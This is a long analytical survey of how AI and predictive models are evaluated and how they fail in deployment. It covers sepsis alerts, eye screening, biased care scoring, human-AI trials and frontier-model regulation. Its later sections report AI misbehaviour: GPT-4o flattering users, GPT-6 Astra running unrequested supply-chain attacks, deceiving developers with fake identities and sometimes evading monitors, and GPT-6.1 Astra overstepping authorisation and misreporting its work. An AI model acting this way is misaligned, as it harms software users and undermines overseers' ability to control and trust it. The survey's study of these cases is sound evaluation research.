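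Another problem appears when researchers count every score instead of one per patient. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports both calculations for 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals ran the model without adjusting it or showing its scores to staff.

The usual calculation, *per stay*, gave an AUC of 0.86. The researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score at any time for everyone else. The calculation *per prediction* gave an AUC of 0.62. Every hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours.

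The per-stay method ignores false alarms that a septic patient set off days before becoming ill. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm. Their median stay was under five hours, compared with almost seven days for patients with sepsis. The per-prediction method has a weakness too, because its result depends on the time window the researchers choose. With a four-hour window, the model scored 0.75 to 0.86 in the four health systems that had adjusted it.

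Predicting rare events produces many false alarms even when a model ranks patients well. Of every 1,000 hospital stays near Boston, about 33 involved sepsis. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged about 20 of those patients and about 120 of the other 967, so about one flagged patient in seven had sepsis. When each prediction was counted separately, only about 4% of alerts were followed by sepsis within eight hours, or 24 false alerts for each true one. If a nurse took five minutes to check each alert, she would spend two hours on false alerts for each true one.

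That might be worth it if she found a patient everyone else had missed, but not if a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. In the four health systems, the model was a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of clinicians in the cases it caught. Neither study measured whether fewer patients died.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

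### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, could in principle give a result in ten minutes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read their eye photographs. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) tested the model on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The model missed fewer cases than the human graders, with slightly more false positives, but the test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

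Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses often photographed patients' eyes in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Nurses also lost time retaking pictures. The clinics uploaded images for processing, and staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

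For safety, the designers had made the system reject unclear photographs rather than guess. This was sensible for the model, but it shifted the burden to patients, who had to take time off work. Google's researchers changed the procedure so that a specialist first reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patient's records. Emma Beede describes this in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020).

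The model itself worked well in the clinics. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. It caught 91.4% of the patients who had it, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. The laboratory test had therefore predicted the model's accuracy quite well, but it included no rejected photographs and so gave no information about them.

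### Good predictions of the wrong thing

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The program automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for extra help. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

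The program predicted the cost of each patient's care about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. By using cost to stand for need, the developer had built that inequality into the score. If equally sick patients had received equal priority, the Black share of those put forward automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers, who had found the bias in stored records, then worked with the developer to change the target to a combination of cost and health. When they tested this change on stored records, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

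In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already working on the problem. OpenAI also thought that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training might have made the flattery worse.

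The early trial tested the model in real use, but its results were misleading. It asked whether users liked the model, which was the wrong measure because people can enjoy flattery that harms them. Cost was also the wrong measure in the hospital. A test that scored flattery on fixed prompts would have been more informative.

### What judges and officials did with the output

In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the default became release without cash bail unless the judge recorded a reason not to. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, 90% of defendants would have gone home immediately without paying bail, but in practice 29% did. The law changed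 how judges set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and within a few years judges were returning to their old habits. Missed hearings and new offences before trial also rose a little.

Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, compared Black and white defendants in the same state. Before the law, judges released the two groups without cash bail at similar rates. Afterwards the rate rose to more than 35% for white defendants but just over 25% for Black defendants. The gap arose partly because judges in whiter counties changed their practice more. Judges were also more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The results are compatible, since Albright studied the first bail decision and Stevenson studied who stayed in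 jail, and both found that geography mattered.

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency caused harm by acting too readily on errors from MiDAS, a system it used from 2013 to 2015 to detect fraud. MiDAS applied fixed rules, not a trained model. One rule spread the pay an employer reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks of that quarter. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and then claimed benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The rule would assign her $400 for every week, so she would appear to have lied.

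The agency then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated silence as evidence of fraud. It demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount and 12% interest, and took payments from wages and tax refunds. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports a state review which found that MiDAS had decided 40,195 fraud cases without human involvement, and that 85% of those decisions were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, of which 44% were wrong. Staff may have received easier cases, so the difference does not measure exactly how much they helped, and the 44% error rate shows that their involvement did not make the decisions reliable.

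### Which failures a better test would have caught

The table sorts these failures by whether an evaluator who had chosen suitable data and a suitable measure of success could have found them with stored data or fixed prompts.

| Case | A better offline test would have caught | Only observation in use could show |
|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Poor ranking of patients before doctors had acted | The surge of alerts in 2020 and the strain on nurses |
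| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | False alerts per prediction, and the effect of muting | Whether staff go on responding, and whether patients benefit |
| Thai eye screening | The rejection of unclear photographs | Slow uploads, time spent retaking pictures, and the cost to patients of extra visits |
| Care allocation | Sicker Black patients receiving the same scores as healthier white ones | How far doctors corrected the scores |
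| GPT-4o update | Flattery | How users behaved after weeks of it |
| Kentucky risk scores | Little of importance | Judges overriding the default and returning to old habits |
| Michigan benefits system | False accusations from averaged pay | How many people never saw the questionnaire |

In six of the seven cases, a better offline test would have caught a serious fault, and in the care allocation case it would have caught nearly all of it. This weakens the predictive claim. These systems had mostly passed tests that measured the wrong outcome or left out difficult cases, so their failures don't prove that every test of a model would have missed the harm.

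However, the better tests all required knowledge of the setting. An evaluator had to know that doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, that clinics photograph eyes in poor light, and that poorer access to care lowers a patient's bills. Someone with only the model and a standard benchmark would have had no reason to look for any of this. In Thailand, Google's engineers could easily have spent a few days in a clinic before testing the model and learned to include blurred photographs in the test set.

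Everything in the right-hand column happened because either people responded to the tool or their circumstances changed after the test. Records from before a tool is introduced cannot include people's responses to it. An evaluator could still estimate some responses beforehand, for example with randomised studies of users. An impact assessment might have led someone to ask who would receive a questionnaire sent to an old account, and an analyst who listed the ways the agency's procedure could go wrong, as in STPA, would have had a good chance of noticing the same problem.

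The middle column looks better than it should because of hindsight. The right test was obvious once Obermeyer and colleagues had pointed out the difference between cost and need, but developers had sold such software for years without running it. Each test in the column also gets full credit, even though nobody had to choose it in advance from hundreds of other possible tests.

### The deployments that worked

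Like accident investigations, these cases start from failures, so they cannot show how often a model that tests well goes on to fail in use. The closest thing to a count that includes successes covers Epic's other tools. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 22 outside studies of tools that Epic sells with the company's own results.

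| What the tool predicts | Epic's AUC | AUC in outside studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Epic's figures were close to the outside results for two tools, slightly high for one and much too high for the other three. A hospital could not have told from Epic's figures alone which tools would perform much worse than reported. The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. Version 1 of the sepsis model scored between 0.54 and 0.72 across nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers publish unfavourable results less often, which would make the averages too high, although the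 failure of a widely used product is also attractive to publish.

AUC does not measure benefit to patients either, and a weak model can sometimes be useful. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with about 600 patients in a Cleveland emergency department. For half of them, Epic's sepsis score put a flag in the record and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. The first version of the model had looked hardly worth installing when judged by its AUC at Michigan. The trial did not test the score and the pharmacist separately, so the pharmacist may have mattered as much as the score.

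Epic says 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025. The two 2026 studies of that version cover 12 hospitals, and staff at three of them never saw the alerts.

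## Controlled experiments with people using models

Before an institution adopts a model, an experimenter can test how people respond to it by giving it to a randomly chosen group and comparing how well they do a task with how well a group without the model does the same task. A test of what happens when people use a system is called a *human interaction evaluation*. It bears directly on the predictive claim, because the experimenter can also have the model do the task alone and see how far the two results agree.

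### How the right answer got lost

The medical trial by Bean and colleagues made this comparison with 1,298 members of the British public. Three doctors wrote ten short cases about problems such as gallstones, pneumonia and a brain haemorrhage, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors listed the conditions that would explain the symptoms. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the three models or to a control group, which mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. An answer counted as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

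The models alone answered correctly far more often than the people who used them, and even the control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of answering correctly. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. The conversations show that the right answer got lost in two places.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
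| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points during the conversation and by at least 34 more between the conversation and the participant's answer. Some of the first drop came from participants leaving out symptoms. In the researchers' sample of 30 conversations, 16 people began with only part of the relevant information, and seven of them supplied more later. The models also misinterpreted what people told them. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case, and another gave a British user part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

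The second loss is harder to blame on the users than it looks. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were right. Of the conditions participants then gave in their answers, 38.7% were right, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Fewer wrong suggestions would have made the choice easier.

Recruiting people is slow, so developers often have a second model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same cases and the same three models giving advice. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and case, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Across the cases, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that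 of real participants. This is probably because simulated patients don't behave much like somebody who asks "Could this be related to stress?", or like the participant who seems to have held back a symptom to test the model.

### Students who beat the model

The students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* also used a version of GPT-4o, and they did far better than a control group without it. They got 77.5% of the diagnoses right, slightly more than the 71.6% the model got alone. The study differed from the British trial in at least three ways.

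The students had already started internal medicine, so they knew which details matter and could sometimes spot a bad answer. One vignette described a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, and the model usually diagnosed a juvenile form of the disease. Two students asked it about the age limit for that form and kept their own correct diagnosis. Others accepted the model's answer, and the share of students who had this case right fell from 73.5% before they consulted the model to 52.9% afterwards.

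Participants also had more to gain from help with this task. One case involved a rare disease that nobody in the control group identified, whereas the British vignettes described common conditions that a good public website explains.

The third difference was how students used the software. They pasted in a standard prompt that asked for five diagnoses with likelihoods and reasons, and staff made anyone who entered an incomplete case enter it again, which removed the problem of missing symptoms. The students with the model had also worked through each case once without it, so they got a second attempt that the control group did not.

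Since all of these changed together, we can't tell from the two trials which mattered most. If the complete case did, then part of the remedy is a better interface, such as one that asks about age, duration and other symptoms before giving an opinion. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) supports this with a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the one they finally accepted. The paper also compares newer models with and without a short instruction about how patients enter care, but calls this a structured demonstration, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

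Models do not always look better in tests without human users. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, on vignettes without recruiting patients. The product recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of vignettes describing clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of those describing problems people could have managed at home.

### Novices in a virus laboratory

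Models now outscore experts on some written tests of virology, so developers and governments worry that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

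Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that the models made no difference. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 recorded stages. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that model users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating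 the result as a worst case, since later models and better software might help more. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller pilot, had already concluded that such studies should describe how AI changes people's behaviour and not try to settle whether it helps with a single statistical test. The stage-by-stage results of the larger trial are a good argument for that view.

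The gain was much larger for work done at a computer. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology problems that could be solved on screen. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. What a person can do with a model beyond what they could do with ordinary tools is usually called *uplift*. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want harmful uplift to become a core measure in AI safety, which would amount to measuring marginal risk in people. The two biology studies show that measured uplift depends heavily on which part of the work the evaluator gives participants.

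### Persuading people who disagree

In the biology laboratory, models helped people less than experts had feared from the results of written tests. But a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that models changed people's political views more than human persuaders did. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 4,055 people hold text conversations with either a model or a human, who tried to change their minds about a political issue. Participants did not know which they were talking to, and they rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The table shows how far each group of humans shifted participants' views, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the models shifted them.

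| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

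In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

The models' advantage came mostly from writing more text, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging platform could impose such limits without changing the model, which supports the practical claim, but a campaign running its own software would have no reason to.

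The number of checkable claims per conversation predicted how persuasive each kind of persuader was, whether or not the claims were true. An evaluator could now roughly estimate a model's persuasiveness by counting checkable claims in transcripts, but it took an experiment on people to show that this count predicts persuasiveness.

The researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. One 14-minute conversation with a paid volunteer is a poor guide to an election campaign, where a model might talk to the same voter many times or never get the voter's attention.

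### An average over 420 papers

Individual trials can be unusual, so a pooled estimate is useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. They reported the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread within a group.

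People working with AI did better than people alone, with *g* = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored higher than about 70% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with *g* = −0.35. The second average comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Results also vary so much between experiments that neither average is much of a guide to any particular use.

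On average, a model's score when tested alone overstates what people achieve with it. This supports the predictive claim, but the same analysis also limits it. The strongest predictor of whether AI helped people was whether it outperformed them when each worked alone, so testing a model alone is informative if the tester also knows how well people do without it. Bean and colleagues' trial is an exception, because the models did far better than the control group but the people using them did worse than that group.

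The losses may not be permanent. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of the work. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of an earlier set of experiments, suggests that people get more from AI when it explains its answers and they find out afterwards whether they were right. Both findings come from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways.

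### Models that have already been replaced

A developer can fairly object that none of these results describe the model on sale today. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026. During the laboratory study of novices, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers added both models in the last weeks.

Bean and colleagues reply that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether their users will do any better. This is reasonable as far as medical knowledge goes, because the old models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, and knowing more medicine could hardly have helped. Models that asked users better questions could have helped, and developers may well have improved that. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with members of the public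 and the models of 2026, so the size of today's gap is unknown.

The pooled results give some support to the idea that the problem persists as models change. An earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI, found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The new analysis shares almost no studies with it and shows the same pattern. However, peer review delays papers, so many of the generative models in the new analysis are probably out of date too.

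Experiments on persuasion and biological uplift have given different results for different models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. On biological uplift, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 OpenAI trial in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild benefit, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold benefit. The trials had different designs, so the larger benefit cannot be attributed entirely to the newer model. Still, an old trial that found little danger is weak evidence that a new model is safe.

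Faster trials would partly help researchers keep up with new models. The persuasion experiments, which used models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended in May 2026, and the first results came out in June. Trials that need eight weeks of laboratory work cannot be done that quickly. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such trials and report that some are building standard task sets and tracking software versions. With the tasks ready, a team could at least start a new trial soon after a model is released.

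Control groups that work without AI are also becoming harder to maintain. METR, which has run trials of AI tools with software developers, reported in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of its developers were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post that quotes this finding, proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next ones. That would show what a new release adds, but not how much people had gained or lost since they started using AI.

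### What the participants did not have to live with

Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each to imagine being ill. None of them was in pain or had a relative telling them to call an ambulance. Because nobody missed treatment after a wrong choice, the trial cannot show how often a pharmacist, a receptionist or a second phone call would have corrected it. The trial usefully measured how often people ended up in a hazardous position, but it did not measure harm.

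In the biology trial, the researchers blocked email and messaging so that each novice would work alone, and they supplied the laboratory and materials. A real group would have to find its own equipment, but its members could divide the work and teach each other. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

A vignette lasting a few minutes also cannot show what an organisation does with a tool over months. Nurses worked with the sepsis alerts for some time before their complaints led a hospital to pause them. Managers may cut staff because a tool exists, or staff may lose skills they no longer practise. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not settle how working with AI affects learning, skill retention or organisational performance.

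Studies in working clinics come closer to ordinary use. The report on the rheumatology trial cites a large study in Kenyan primary care, where clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI support. That reduction reflects the clinics as well as the model, so the same software could give a different result elsewhere, as identical scanners did in Barley's two hospitals.

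## The case for acting on the model itself

Proponents of model-centric safety start from the problem that nobody has time to run a trial in every clinic, even though the same software can help patients in one and do little in the next. A handful of companies train the most capable models and thousands of organisations build on them, so proponents want developers and regulators to check a model for dangers before it reaches those organisations.

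### The argument for going upstream

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first full statements of the argument. They focused on frontier models, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that may threaten public safety. They saw three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use, and capabilities spread as people copy, steal or imitate models. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement powers. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models the rules would cover. Cullen O'Keefe, who later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, was also a co-author.

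*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, set out what developers should measure. Capability evaluations test whether a model could do serious damage, and alignment evaluations test whether it is inclined to. They defined extreme risks as those involving harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause such harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. They left out the context of use on purpose, because the developer cannot know who will end up with the model. They accepted that their tests would miss risks that depend on how a model interacts with the rest of the world.

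Much of the case for acting on the model itself rests on timing. A developer trains a model once, and its faults then carry over into the search engines, hospital software and coding tools that use it. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with some skill can train the safeguards away. Training and the release decision are therefore the last points at which one organisation can change every copy.

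Deployers are also badly placed to find the most worrying capabilities. A rail company that installs a chatbot to answer questions about train times has no reason to check whether the model behind it can break into a computer network, and would struggle to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the evaluator Irregular found that testers can see what recent models can do in cybersecurity only after letting them work through very large amounts of text.

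Some harms are too large to wait for and learn from afterwards. Doctors published the bromism case partly so that colleagues would recognise the next one, but nobody would accept an epidemic as a way of finding out that a model can help cause one. Larger harms also need stronger defences. A filter that stops 99% of phishing emails is useful, but if a hypothetical 1,000 groups tried to start an epidemic, a barrier that stopped 99% of them would let ten through.

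A more recent argument is that defences outside the model get weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, called alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour by the company's models. OpenAI also monitors Astra whenever a customer lets the model use tools. But it found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. If monitoring works only on models that cannot or will not evade it, deployers who rely on monitors also depend on a property of the model.

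### Fifty deployments of one model

Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose 50 organisations deploy the same model and each uses it a million times. The model makes an error in 2% of uses, and a tenth of the errors harm somebody, which gives 1,000,000 errors and 100,000 harms. If the developer halves the error rate, it prevents 50,000 harms. If one deployer halves the share of errors that cause harm, perhaps by having staff check the answers, it prevents 1,000 of the 2,000 harms in its own deployment.

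The developer's advantage is fifty to one because there are 50 deployments. If all 50 deployers made the same improvement, together they would prevent as many harms as the developer. The developer's advantage therefore depends on how hard it is to get 50 organisations to act, and a regulator who could make all of them check their answers would have the same leverage.

It also matters whether the harm is spread evenly. Suppose 1% of errors cause harm in each of 49 of the deployments, but half of the errors cause harm in the fiftieth, a benefits office that acts on the model's answers automatically. The 49 deployments then cause 9,800 harms in total, and the benefits office causes 10,000. Halving the model's error rate prevents 9,900 harms. If caseworkers catch nine in ten errors at the benefits office, they prevent 9,000, and the other 49 organisations do not have to do anything.

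People may also check a model's answers less as errors become rarer. In the original example, if this raised the share of the improved model's errors that cause harm from 10% to 15%, the developer would prevent only 25,000 harms. At 20%, it would prevent none.

The calculation fails completely when correct output causes the harm. Suppose one correct answer in 1,000 hurts somebody, as when face recognition correctly identifies a dissident for the secret police. The 49 million correct answers then cause 49,000 harms. Halving the error rate turns half a million errors into correct answers, which adds 500 harms. The phisher's request for an ordinary email is similar, because a model that writes better only makes the email more convincing.

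Even here, a developer may be able to change something other than accuracy, such as the quantity the model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues tested for the hospital program. A developer can also train a model to refuse a whole category of requests, which restores the fifty-to-one advantage but also multiplies the burden on legitimate users by fifty.

### Compute thresholds

Regulators have to identify frontier models before anyone knows what the models can do. One common method is a *compute threshold*, a number of training calculations above which extra duties apply. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, used 10²⁶ for most models.

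A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 20,000 such chips would need about two months. Only an organisation with a large data centre can do this, and it has to plan the work in advance. A threshold at this level therefore does not affect most universities and small firms, and a regulator can use it to identify whom to talk to before training is over. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives examples of what the regulator could then require, including tests for dangerous capabilities, estimates of how likely and severe the main risks are, and security measures.

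Training compute is a rough guide to capability, which is a rough guide to risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) therefore recommend using thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide what precautions those models need. Sara Hooker (2024) is more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

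A count of training computation largely misses at least two ways of gaining capability. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so needs less computation of its own. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the company's safety report as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The other is computation spent after training. AISI showed that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more of it. A customer with a large budget can also let a model use more, so some of the model's measured capability depends on the deployment, and a threshold on training computation misses it.

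### Different models in the same test

AISI compared OpenAI's models in the same environment and found large differences between them, which suggests that harm depends on the model as well as on circumstances.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes AISI's September 2026 report on how often three models carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on). The attack took place in a simulation, nobody had asked for it, and the filters that normally block such activity were off. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. The older models never asked for permission, whereas GPT-6 Astra often did, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as approval.

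The second comparison is about what the models can do when someone gives them the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had not deliberately built any weaknesses into. The run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Runs with a completed attack nobody asked for | Zero Energy runs solved |
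|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not reported | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff, and a mistake in its set-up let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. The result is therefore much better evidence of a difference between models than of what would happen to a real company. A deployer would have had little chance of discovering that difference itself, because a typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra about 43 hours and cost $429, and AISI needed a security company's help to build the network.

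These comparisons are good evidence that the model matters, but OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described it as the better aligned model. Both results could be right. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its tests, while OpenAI's came from everyday work, and a model may improve on everyday work while getting worse on tests based on past incidents. A single alignment score would hide this difference, so an evaluator ranking two models still has to decide which uses matter.

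The size of the effect doesn't settle the matter either. GPT-6 Astra attacked between four and five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation, while OpenAI reported a hundredfold difference from changing the software around its models in ExploitGym. The software around a model can therefore matter at least as much as the model, although the two figures come from different tests and don't show that it matters more in general. AISI warned that all such results may be unreliable if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is in a simulation.

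### One decision not to release

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

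This is an example of upstream leverage. One decision kept the model out of ChatGPT, Codex and any products customers might have built on it, without relying on deployers to notice a problem. The developer can also act earlier. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter security requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

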